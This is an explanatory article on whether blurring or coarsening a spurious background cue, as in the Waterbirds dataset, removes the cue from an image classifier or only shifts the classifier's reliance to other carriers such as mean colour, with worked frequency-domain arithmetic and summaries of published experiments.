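# Does blurring or coarsening a spurious cue remove it from an image classifier or only relocate it?

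## What do removal and relocation of a cue mean?

An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that learns from labelled pictures to label new ones. Training doesn't specify which part of a picture should determine the label. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does. Researchers call this a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which the literature often conflates. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, while a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Shortcut learning is training that produces such a model.

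One simple remedy for a spurious cue is to blur the part of the picture that carries it or lower its resolution. Whether this removes the cue depends on whether "remove" means that the information is gone from the picture or that the classifier has stopped using it. Either can happen without the other, as a well-known set of bird pictures shows.

### The Waterbirds data

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two older photograph collections. They cut each bird out of its original picture along its outline and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of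 landbirds appear on land. The label is waterbird or landbird. The spurious attribute, meaning the fact that the cue conveys, is "water" or "land".

Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups of very unequal size. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the counts. The last column below shows how a rule that used only the background would perform.

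| Bird | Background | Training images | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 100% correct |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 0% correct |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 0% correct |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 100% correct |

The rule gets 4,555 of 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, without using any information about the birds, so average accuracy is a poor guide here. The usual alternative is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the classifier does worst. The rule's worst-group accuracy is zero.

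Real classifiers show the same split. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, in several ways and weighted the average test accuracy by the group sizes in the training data. After a single pass through the training images, the network's accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, it scored 95.7% and 21.3%. When trained until it fitted every training image, it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. Across the three classifiers, average accuracy varied by only 3.5 percentage points, while worst-group accuracy varied by 53.3.

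Newer training recipes have not eliminated the fault. Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9% accuracy on the worst group for ordinary training, against 93.6% overall. When they left out the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% and overall accuracy to 68.4%. They measured overall accuracy as plain accuracy on a test set where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so a rule that used only the background would get 50%. Their classifier was therefore relying heavily on the background but still using the bird to some extent.

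### Why blur the background?

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of itself and its neighbours. In a water scene, it removes the ripples and foam but leaves a broad patch of blue or grey. Coarsening lowers the resolution. Reducing a 224-by-224 image to 8 by 8, for example, leaves 64 pixels instead of 50,176, each covering a large tile of the original. Both operations discard fine detail, and a wider blur or larger tiles discard more.

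Blurring or coarsening a cue is attractive because the alternatives require more. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted from earlier work for use with large neural networks, trains the network to lower its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. Someone must first record the background type of every training image. The method also needs some images that break the usual pairing of object and background. In Roder and Schweighofer's runs, it reached 82.2% accuracy on the worst group with those images and 27.6% without them. Background swapping, which puts each object in front of scenes from other images, doesn't need such images, but it does need a mask marking where the object is, usually a way to fill the hole the object leaves, and a step that pastes the parts together.

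Neither method requires anyone to label which pictures show water. Blurring the background requires only the mask, while coarsening the whole picture requires no mask but degrades the bird along with the scene.

The mask has to be reasonably accurate. Roder and Schweighofer trained their mask detector on 287 roughly annotated images. Annotations that included extra background around the bird did little harm, but those that labeled parts of the bird as background cut accuracy sharply. That result concerns swapping, but a mask that is too tight would hurt blurring too, because it would blur the bird's edges, which the classifier should use.

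### Survival, relocation and removal

Suppose an engineer blurs the background of every Waterbirds training image and trains a new classifier. To describe what can happen, it helps to have a word for the places where a cue can sit. A carrier is any part or property of an image from which one can read the spurious attribute or the label without looking at the object itself. The texture of the water is one carrier and its colour is another, even though they occupy the same pixels. Three definitions follow:

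- Survival: it is still possible to read the spurious attribute from the edited region. Someone shown only the blurred background could tell water from land.
- Relocation: the classifier's reliance moves from the weakened carrier to another carrier.
- Removal: it is no longer possible to read the attribute from the edited region, and reliance has not moved to another carrier.

Reliance here means how much a classifier's output changes when a cue changes and the rest of the image stays the same. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as a difference of scores,

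Δ = z(x) − z(x without the cue),

where z is the network's score for the class it predicted on the original image x. As they observe, the predicted label need not flip for Δ to be large. A classifier may owe a good part of its "waterbird" score to the water and still answer "waterbird" when the water goes.

Whether a cue survives and whether it relocates are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. A cue survives if the edited images still contain it. One can test this without the bird classifier by training a fresh network, an audit classifier, to tell water from land using only the edited images. Relocation concerns how a bird classifier uses the cue, and testing it means comparing a classifier trained on the original images with one trained on the edited images.

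A cue can remain fully intact in an image without the classifier using it. Roder and Schweighofer's swapping method shows this fairly clearly. They took only training images in which bird and background agree, shuffled the backgrounds among the birds, and trained on the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 33.4% to about 92%. The bird classifier had largely stopped relying on the backgrounds, even though the lakes and forests in the test images were as clear as before and an audit classifier could still have identified them easily.

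An invented case with the same birds shows the opposite problem. Suppose the first classifier recognises water by its ripples and ignores colour. The engineer blurs the backgrounds, which removes the ripples, and trains a new network. Blue still goes with waterbirds 95% of the time, so the new network learns to rely on blue instead, and the worst group may do as badly as before. If the engineer measured only the response to fine texture, the repair would look completely successful. The attribute has survived in the edited region and reliance has relocated within that region, so "the background" is too imprecise a name for a carrier.

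A drop in accuracy on some group is weaker evidence of relocation than it looks. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple linear model in which a core feature (the bird) and several shortcuts each add to or subtract from a total, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the bird has a weight of 1.5, and the background and a second cue each have a weight of 2. When the background points the right way and the second cue points the wrong way, the total is 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, so the classifier gets those images right. Neutralising the background reduces the total to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the classifier gets them wrong, even though the second cue's weight hasn't changed.

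In the logistic-regression version of Alavi's model, the weight on the second cue has not changed, even though the classifier appears to have turned to it. The background had happened to cancel the second cue's errors, and it no longer does. The worst case, in which both cues mislead, has improved from −2.5 to −0.5. Deep networks may not behave like this model, but the arithmetic is reason enough to measure reliance directly rather than infer it from one group's accuracy.

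Wang and Lu distinguish a cue that is "no longer visible" from one that is "no longer relied upon". Their experiment tests removal inside the network, which is narrower than their subtitle's claim that classifiers keep using cues after removal. They run a network on an image and on a copy without the cue, then replace the internal features at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. This largely restores the cue-free answer at early layers but stops working at later ones, because the cue's influence has spread to other locations. Replacing the pixels themselves simply yields the cue-free copy, so the difficulty concerns replacements made deep inside the network, whereas blurring acts on the pixels, before the cue's influence has spread.

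### Where reliance can go

The nearest place a cue can relocate to is the coarse colour and brightness of the same region, as in the ripple example, because a blur is designed to preserve them.

Other objects in the scene may also correlate with the label. Cutting the birds out of their original photographs removed most of these objects from Waterbirds, but ordinary photographs of waterbirds contain boats and reeds. For this reason, UrbanCars, a later benchmark, correlates both the background and a second object with the label.

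A cue can also be an incidental feature of the object, such as the bird's size or position in the frame. If seabirds tend to be photographed from further away, a bird that looks small is evidence for "waterbird", and a classifier can use that evidence without being able to tell a gull from a sparrow. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position, notes that little is known about how well existing remedies for spurious features work when these two vary.

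Finally, the edit itself leaves traces. Blurring the background behind a sharp bird creates a visible seam, and the shape of the seam or the strength of the blur could differ between classes.

This list omits reliance on the beak, feet and plumage because blurring the background is meant to make the classifier rely more on the bird.

Worst-group accuracy, as usually computed, detects some of these relocations and misses others. The four Waterbirds groups are defined by bird type (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). If a classifier switched from relying on ripples to relying on the color blue, the failure would still show up in the group accuracies, since blue also indicates water. If it switched to relying on bird size, accuracy might stay high in all four groups, and the failure would appear only when large and small seabirds were tested separately.

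### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that may help explain why a network prefers one carrier to another. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training set. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

To vary one without the other, they made artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The predictivity of each is the probability that its sign matches the label. They multiplied each number by its own scaling factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two results to make the network's input. Raising the scaling factor makes a feature larger in the input without changing its relation to the label. They compared the network with the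 statistically optimal classifier for the same data, which gives "too much" reliance on the shortcut a definite meaning.

When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks favoured the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut was scaled up 64-fold, they over-relied on it even when it was correct only 85% of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units.

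The accompanying theory, for a simplified network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU), predicts that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the scaling factor and μ is a number that grows with predictivity. If the background is right 95% of the time and the bird 99% of the time, their values of μ are about 1.64 and 2.33. The network is then more sensitive to the background once the background is more than about 1.4 times as available as the bird. The derivation rests on several approximations, so this figure is at best a rough guide for a real network, but it suggests that a small advantage in availability can outweigh a real disadvantage in predictivity.

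Blurring mostly affects a, by making the water fainter and harder to extract. It need not change μ as long as some trace of the water remains legible, because 95% of the waterbirds are still on water. The classifier may therefore rely less on the background even though the background can remain just as useful for predicting the label. A longer training run or a larger network that can extract the faint version could still learn to use it.

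Hermann and colleagues filtered fine detail out of only the background of Waterbirds images during training, and their classifiers came to rely more on the bird. Their score compares reliance on the bird and the background using images where the two point to different labels, so it cannot detect a shift to relying on something else in the image.

Another of their experiments gives a reason to expect a blurred background to still compete with other cues. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle larger. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network above, learned to rely more on the circle's colour. When the circle was four times the size of the square, this happened even if the square's colour was the better predictor. Area alone had made the circle's colour more available, and a blurred lake covers as many pixels as a sharp one.

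## What survives blurring and downsampling?

When a picture of a lake is blurred, how much of each detail survives depends on its size. The usual measure of size is spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across the picture. A water scene that is dark on its left half and bright on its right has a frequency of one cycle per image. A swell with eight crests has a frequency of 8, and ripples 4 pixels apart in a 224-pixel picture have a frequency of 56. Any picture is a sum of such waves, running in different directions, plus a constant, the picture's mean colour.

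### What a blur does to a wave

The standard blur is the Gaussian blur, in which nearer pixels count for more in the average. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, sets the width of the blur in pixels. A wave that goes through this filter keeps its position and its frequency. Only its height shrinks, by the factor

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²),

which engineers call the transfer function. Here f is the frequency in cycles per pixel, so a wave with 4 cycles across 224 pixels has f = 4/224 ≈ 0.0179. With σ = 8 pixels the exponent is −2π² × 64 × 0.000319 ≈ −0.40, and the wave keeps exp(−0.40), or 67%, of its height.

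The table gives the result for other frequencies. Its last column covers coarsening to 8 by 8, which averages tiles 28 pixels wide.

| Cycles per image | Distance between crests | Height left after blur, σ = 8 | Height left in 8-by-8 tile averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean colour) | none | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 224 pixels | 97.5% | about 97.5% |
| 4 | 56 pixels | 67% | up to 64% |
| 8 | 28 pixels | 20% | 0% |
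| 16 | 14 pixels | 0.2% | 0% |

Gaussian blurring and tile averaging have nearly the same effect on broad patches of light and colour, but they treat finer waves differently. A row of 8 tiles can't display more than 4 cycles, so any finer wave that gets through the averaging reappears at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. For example, a wave of 12 cycles keeps up to 21% of its height in the tile averages, where it looks like a wave of 4 cycles, but only 2.7% under the Gaussian blur. Software that shrinks a picture by taking every 28th pixel, without averaging, keeps fine ripples at full height under a false frequency, so two programs that both "reduce the image to 8 by 8" can leave different traces of the same water.

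Even a wide blur only partly removes the coarsest waves. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026), a study of how networks tell photographs from generated pictures, uses blurs of up to σ = 40 on 256-pixel images. By the formula, a blur of σ = 40 leaves 62% of the amplitude of a wave with 1 cycle per image and 15% for a wave with 2. A blur of any width preserves the mean colour, because H(0) = 1.

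H(f) never reaches zero, so someone with perfect arithmetic could undo the blur and recover the ripples. But stored images usually have only 256 levels of brightness per colour. Suppose a ripple at 16 cycles per image swings 50 levels either side of the mean. After the σ = 8 blur it swings by 0.08 of a level, and rounding erases it on an otherwise flat surface. A ripple of the same initial strength at 8 cycles per image would still swing by 10 levels.

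### Less information can be easier to use

Let A be the spurious attribute (water or land), X the original picture and T(X) the edited one. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

I(A; T(X)) ≤ I(A; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. So a blur can't add information about the background to a picture. The theorem assumes that the edit works from the picture alone. An engineer who blurred the waterbird photographs harder than the landbird photographs would break that assumption, because the strength of the blur would then carry the label.

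A blurred cue is not necessarily harder for a classifier to use. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract with full knowledge of the statistics and unlimited computation, whereas a network in training has a finite set of images and tends to learn easy patterns first. If an edit removes a lot of irrelevant variation and very little of the cue, the ideal reader gains nothing, but the cue may become much easier for the network to learn.

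Averaging pixels can make a brightness cue easier to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose water backgrounds are brighter than land backgrounds by 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each pixel also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Someone who sees one pixel guesses best by setting a threshold halfway between the two averages. The threshold is 0.05, or a quarter of a standard deviation, from each average, so the guess is right about 60% of the time. Averaging an 8-by-8 block of pixels leaves the difference between water and land at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √64 = 8, to 0.025. The threshold is now two standard deviations from each average, and the guess is right about 98% of the time.

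The inequality still holds, because an ideal classifier given the original 64 pixels would have averaged them and also scored 98%. The edit did the averaging in advance.

In real photographs the gain is smaller, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and their variations cancel less when averaged. If every pair of pixels in the block had a correlation of 0.1, the block average would separate water from land with about 77% accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5, accuracy would be 64%, hardly better than with a single pixel. A convolutional network can also learn to average pixels itself, so averaging them in advance helps it less than the comparison with one pixel suggests.

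Even so, the example qualifies the idea that blurring a background makes its cue less available. Blurring makes the ripples less available, but the mean brightness may stay as available as before or become more so, because the blur removes the finer variation around it.

In one medical imaging study, a network classified processed images more accurately than the originals, even though the processed images held no more information. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged slices of prostate tissue in infrared light at ten wavelengths, then stained the same slices and photographed them in ordinary colour. They trained a ResNet50 from scratch to say whether a small tile of tissue contained tumour. Test accuracy was 83.9% on the stained images and 76.4% on the infrared ones. They then trained a second network to turn infrared images into imitations of stained ones, and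 the tumour classifier trained on these imitations reached 83.2%.

By the data-processing inequality, an imitation can't contain more information about the tumour in a given tile than the infrared image from which the network made it. The translation network was trained on other tissue, so it could add general knowledge of what a stain looks like, but nothing about that tile. The accuracies have wide margins (about 4 to 5 percentage points either way). The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve separates the two more clearly, at 89.4% for the imitations and 83.0% for the infrared originals, with margins of 2 to 3 points. Translation is a far more elaborate edit than a blur, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over, but a blur can also improve a classifier's results without adding information about the image.

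Oh and colleagues tested extreme coarsening on the same tissue. They averaged the images into larger and larger blocks, enlarged them to the original size and retrained the classifier each time, until each image was a single uniform colour. At that point, accuracy had fallen by more than 20 percentage points for the stained images but by less than half a point for the infrared images. The classifier trained on uniform infrared "colours" assigned the same label as the full-resolution one on 84% of tiles, which suggests that the full-resolution classifier had relied little on spatial detail. The averages of the ten infrared channels contain so much chemical information that no amount of blurring could have hidden the label.

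### When the shortcut sits in the part that a blur keeps

A blur keeps low frequencies and removes high ones. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, did the opposite, deleting the lowest frequencies and keeping the rest. This helped a great deal on several kinds of image, which it should not have done if the networks' shortcuts depended on fine detail.

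They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns and arranges them in a grid, with the coarsest in the top-left corner. They treated each diagonal of the grid as one frequency component, set chosen components to zero in all three colour channels and converted the result back into an image. They did this to both training and test images, and trained a new network from scratch for every number of deleted components. In a separate measurement, they kept the training images fixed, deleted one component at a time from the test images and took the loss of accuracy as that component's contribution.

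Most of their datasets were "texture-driven", meaning that fine patterns spread over the whole image identify the class:

- scans of colorectal tissue (77,000 images, 14 classes)
- fabrics (350,000 images, 27 classes)
- ground surfaces such as leaves and grass (30,000 images, 40 classes)
- real photographs mixed with AI-generated pictures (35,000 images, 2 classes)

The added datasets were galaxy and satellite images, which mix texture with shape, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures of everyday things such as ships and dogs.

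With unedited training images, a few of the lowest frequency components contributed by far the most on the texture tasks. Deleting high or middle frequencies made little difference to accuracy, but deleting the lowest ones raised it on all four tasks, by up to 10% on test images from the same source as the training images. Şirin and colleagues call this a low-frequency shortcut, meaning that the network relies heavily on low frequencies but is more accurate without them.

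The ground-surface results are especially relevant to blurring because the first component, a single number per colour channel, is effectively the picture's mean colour, the only thing that every blur leaves unchanged. Averaged over six training set-ups with one optimizer, deleting only that component raised accuracy from 69.0% to 76.0%. With another optimizer, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 76.1%. Deleting up to seven more components left both averages between 75% and 77%, so nearly all of the benefit came from removing the mean colour. Subtracting each picture's mean is also an ordinary way to normalise images, so part of the gain may come from easier training rather than from removing a misleading cue. The components' uneven contributions suggest that the classifier was using mean colour as a shortcut, but they don't establish how much of the gain came from removing that shortcut.

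Gains were larger when the test images differed from the training images. Artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, cut the accuracy of the ordinary networks by as much as 70%. Deleting low frequencies recovered up to 40%. A mild Gaussian blur of the test images barely affected the ordinary networks because it preserved what they relied on. Şirin and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of objects in four kinds of natural settings and tested them on a fifth. Deleting low frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one case and 4% in another.

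They attribute the shortcut to background features such as shading and camera effects. That is plausible, but the experiments only show which frequencies carry the cue, not what in the scene produced it.

Low frequencies aren't misleading in themselves, as CIFAR-10 shows. The lowest 22 components contributed fairly evenly there, and deleting low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. Deleting more than six components made accuracy drop sharply. The coarse part of a CIFAR-10 image is largely the outline of the object, such as a ship or a dog, and a network should use it. Results for the galaxy and satellite images fell in between. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by about 1%, while accuracy on corrupted ones rose by 3 to 7%.

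Deleting low frequencies improved ordinary accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of four networks and three datasets. With two vision transformers, which process an image as separate square patches, it helped on tissue and ground surfaces but not on fabrics. The fabric pictures show fashion models wearing the garments, so they contain a body and a photographic background as well as cloth.

Şirin and colleagues shrank the ground-surface and tissue images from 224 pixels wide to 112 and then 56, and trained networks at each size. Lowering the resolution made the networks rely more on the lowest-frequency component, which is the mean colour. Its contribution rose from 28% to 41% and then 47% for ground surfaces, and from 24% to 33% and then 35% for tissue. This happens because shrinking an image amounts to keeping only the low-frequency corner of the grid, which leaves the network with fewer alternatives.

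This is evidence against coarsening the whole picture, which needs no mask. It is weaker evidence against coarsening only the background, because the bird would keep its fine detail and the classifier could still rely on it instead of the blurred water.

### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

An audit classifier directly tests what a blur leaves behind. The most extensive tests of this kind concern an unusual attribute, the dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros proposed this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". It is useful here because nobody planned the differences between the datasets, so nobody knows in advance which carriers of the attribute to blur.

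Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a modern convolutional network to identify which of three large datasets an image came from. YFCC consists of photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp consist of captioned images from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, the network identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty people with a background in machine learning, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Liu and He then degraded all the training and test images and trained again.

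In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) repeated the game with a much wider range of edits. They also used a shorter training run, which lowered the starting accuracy to 82.0%. One edit turned the images grey and removed every frequency above about 40 cycles per image, and another removed everything below that frequency. The most drastic edit replaced each image with its mean colour.

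| Edit to all training and test images | Accuracy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Gaussian blur, radius 3 | 80.9% | Liu and He |
| Gaussian blur, radius 5 | 78.1% | Liu and He |
| Resolution of 64 by 64 | 78.4% | Liu and He |
| Resolution of 32 by 32 | 68.4% | Liu and He |
| None, shorter training | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Grey, low frequencies only | 70.4% | Zeng and colleagues |
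| Grey, high frequencies only | 79.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Mean colour only | 48.5% | Zeng and colleagues |

At 32 by 32 pixels, the network kept about two thirds of its advantage over chance. Even when each picture was reduced to a single colour, the network scored 15 points above chance, slightly more than the people managed with the full pictures. Most of that came from YFCC, whose pictures are darker on average. CC and DataComp have similar mean colours, and the network often confused them. An extreme blur therefore preserves YFCC's darkness but removes much of the difference between CC and DataComp, so whether an attribute survives depends on which two things one wants to tell apart.

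The frequency results also show that low and high frequencies can both carry the same attribute. Low frequencies alone gave 70.4% accuracy and high frequencies alone gave 79.2%, so a filter that removed either half would have left a classifier with plenty of usable information. The cutoff at 40 cycles per image is much gentler than the σ = 8 blur, which leaves almost nothing above 16 cycles per image. When Zeng and colleagues varied the cutoff, accuracy stayed high over most of the range and fell at the strictest settings.

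Researchers disagree about what the networks were using to tell the collections apart. Liu and He took the results under blur and noise as evidence that low-level traces, such as those of JPEG compression, weren't the main explanation, and that the network was using something about the images' content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that blur and noise leave another low-level trace in place. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing a large photograph to the network's input size leaves a slightly different interpolation pattern from resizing a small one.

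In the first of three experiments, they gave trained networks 1,000 computer-made textures that depicted nothing. When the textures were 100 pixels across, a size common in DataComp, three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. In the second experiment, they shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224 before training, to disturb the interpolation pattern. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In the third, they shrank each image to 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size and took the difference between the result and the original, leaving only the detail lost in resizing. Networks trained on this detail reached 88–89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the images themselves.

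The textures are the strongest evidence, because they contain no content and the networks still sorted them largely by size. The images left after subtracting a smoothed copy are weaker evidence because they still show the edges of objects, and Zeng and colleagues found that outlines alone allow about 71 to 73% accuracy. The drop after shrinking images to 112 pixels and enlarging them again is also hard to compare with Liu and He's smaller losses at 64 by 64, because Saleknia and Sabokrou trained on 10,000 images per collection and Liu and He on a million. More data may let a network learn a faint cue that it would miss with a smaller sample.

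The dispute matters less for removing a cue than for studying datasets, because on either reading the attribute could still be detected after edits that destroyed most of the visible detail. It does affect what to edit next. On Zeng and colleagues' reading, the next candidates are the objects and scenes in the pictures. If Saleknia and Sabokrou are right, much of the cue lay in a resizing pattern that no inspection of the pictures would have revealed.

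### Which cues go and which stay

A rule of thumb from the transfer function is that a blur removes the difference between two backgrounds if they have the same average colour over any area about as wide as the blur. A bamboo forest and a broadleaf forest of the same green differ mainly in fine texture, so a wide enough blur makes them indistinguishable. A lake and a forest usually differ in average colour too, and blurring doesn't remove that difference.

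Fine texture is the clearest example of a cue that blurring and downsampling should remove, but small text can leave a detectable trace. Some photographs of horses in Pascal VOC, an older benchmark, carry a tag naming their source, and networks have learned to recognise horses by it. On a hypothetical tag 60 pixels wide and 10 high, with dark letters covering 30% of its area, a blur with σ = 8 makes the letters unreadable but leaves a grey smudge. At the tag's centre, about 14% of the contrast between ink and paper remains, so if the letters were 200 levels darker than the paper, the smudge is about 28 levels darker. The blur therefore works if the cue is the label's wording, but a classifier that relies on the presence of a label in that corner can still detect it from the smudge.

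Thin marks behave the same way. The blur spreads a long, straight scratch 2 pixels wide over a much wider band, leaving about a tenth of its contrast at the centre. A network could still detect that band on a plain background, but the variation in a busy background would probably hide it. Closely spaced dark and light marks lose more contrast than a single dark mark because averaging cancels them out.

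Large or smooth cues should survive blurring, such as the blue of open water, a sky that brightens towards the top, the height of the horizon, a boat that fills a quarter of the frame, or the darkening towards the corners from some lenses. Many of these are also the cues people are least likely to list when they look for faults in a dataset, because they seem to be part of the lighting rather than the scene.

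A spurious cue can be invisible to people. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a method that Model and Shamir used in 2015 on older object-recognition collections. They cut from each image a small piece of background that looked blank and contained no part of the object, and used these pieces to detect bias and compare its extent across the collections. Whether blurring would remove the cue from such a piece depends on what the network uses. Averaging would remove most of the camera's sensor noise, but it would make a slight difference in lighting between classes photographed on different days easier to detect.

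## Does a coarser background reduce reliance on it?

A trace of water in a blurred background matters only if the classifier uses it. The direct test would be to blur only the backgrounds of a training set such as Waterbirds at several strengths, train a classifier on each version and compare worst-group accuracy. Hermann and colleagues came closest when they filtered fine detail out of Waterbirds backgrounds during training, and their classifiers shifted towards relying on the bird. A short search found no other study that coarsens only the background in training, and no study, including theirs, that then checks whether reliance moved to another cue.

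The remaining evidence is indirect. Some researchers have blurred or blanked backgrounds only at test time, and others have trained on stronger edits, such as black or swapped backgrounds. Others have built networks that process all or most of an image coarsely, though mostly for other purposes.

### How much a background gives away

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, introduced ImageNet-9, a benchmark that measures how far classifiers depend on backgrounds in ordinary photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dogs, vehicles, insects and fish, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each. They then made edited versions of these pictures, including the following:

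- Only-BG-T: strips of the surrounding background cover the box that contained the object.
- Only-FG: the object stands on black.
- Mixed-Same: the object stands on a background from another image of the same class.
- Mixed-Rand: the object stands on a background from an image of a random class.

For the last three, an automatic tool called GrabCut traced the object's outline.

A network trained solely on Only-BG-T pictures, which contain no object, correctly classified 50% of new Only-BG-T pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. It did almost as well on unedited photographs (49%). Backgrounds in ImageNet therefore contain a good deal of information about the label.

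Xiao and colleagues measured how far ordinary classifiers depend on backgrounds by subtracting accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same, a difference they called the BG-gap. Both sets contain cut-out objects with the same rough edges, so the gap mostly reflects whether the background agrees with the object. It was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on an enlarged version of the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. The researchers couldn't explain why the gap was smaller for the second group. Training on finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

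More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, but they also classified background-only pictures better. A network can therefore get better at classifying images from the background alone while depending on the background less.

In a small test in the same work, Xiao and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of test images and found that standard networks scored higher than on black backgrounds but lower than on Mixed-Same. They don't report the accuracies or the strength of the blur. A ResNet50 trained on the enlarged nine-class set scored 84.1% on black backgrounds and 89.9% on Mixed-Same, so a network like that one would score between those two figures on blurred backgrounds. They expected this result because a blurred background still correlates slightly with the label. That explanation is probably right, but a black background is also a harsher and stranger edit than a blurred one,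 and that alone could explain the higher accuracy with blur.

Later results on ImageNet-9 are incomplete. *MaskTune* (2022), a method that hides the features a network relied on in a first round of training so that it has to learn others, beat an ordinary ResNet50 by 2.5 points on Only-FG and 1.2 points on Mixed-Same. These scores don't show how much the network relied on backgrounds, because calculating the BG-gap also requires the Mixed-Rand score. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) edited backgrounds while training networks on unlabelled pictures. Removing backgrounds and swapping them both produced large gains on ImageNet-9, and swapping generally worked at least as well as removal.

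A short search found no ImageNet-9 scores for models from 2025 or 2026, but results on Waterbirds suggest that models still rely on backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer tested several large models without training them on the task. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, scored 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, which can follow written instructions, scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background and significantly worse without that instruction.

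### Editing at test time, in training or both

An engineer can blur the backgrounds of the test images, the training images, or both. Blurring only the test images leaves the classifier unchanged and shows how it responds to blurred backgrounds. Blurring only the training images produces a new classifier, which is then used on images with sharp backgrounds. Blurring both keeps training and use alike but requires a mask for every image the classifier is given.

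Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on all the others. Their results for black backgrounds, which remove all background detail, show how much the choice of version matters.

| Training backgrounds | Test backgrounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 86.0% |
| Original | Black | 63.2% |
| Black | Original | 54.6% |
| Black | Black | 84.2% |

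The last row shows that a network can reach 84.2% accuracy without any background, although the outline of the cut-out may have helped it. The 23-point drop between the first two rows therefore has at least two causes. The network had learned to use backgrounds, which were now missing, and it had not been trained on objects surrounded by black.

A drop in accuracy on edited test pictures doesn't by itself show how much of the loss comes from reliance on the background and how much from the disturbance of editing. Mixed-Same helps separate the two because it disturbs the picture but keeps a background of the right class. The network trained on original pictures scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same, 12 points below its score on unedited pictures. On Mixed-Rand it lost another 20 points. Treating the full 32-point loss as dependence on the background would overstate that dependence by more than half.

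Blurring the background alters an image less than blacking it out, but has the same problem. *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024) applied a Gaussian blur to the object inside its bounding box instead of to the background. For the few classes examined, an object-centred network's features moved as a whole to a different region of feature space, while a scene-centred network's features stayed roughly in place. A classifier has learned nothing about features in the new region, so its predictions there may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the cue.

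Blurring the background of a test image could also push a network towards classes such as birds and insects. In photographs, a sharp subject on a smooth background often comes from a long lens or a close-up, and people photograph birds and insects that way more often than vehicles.

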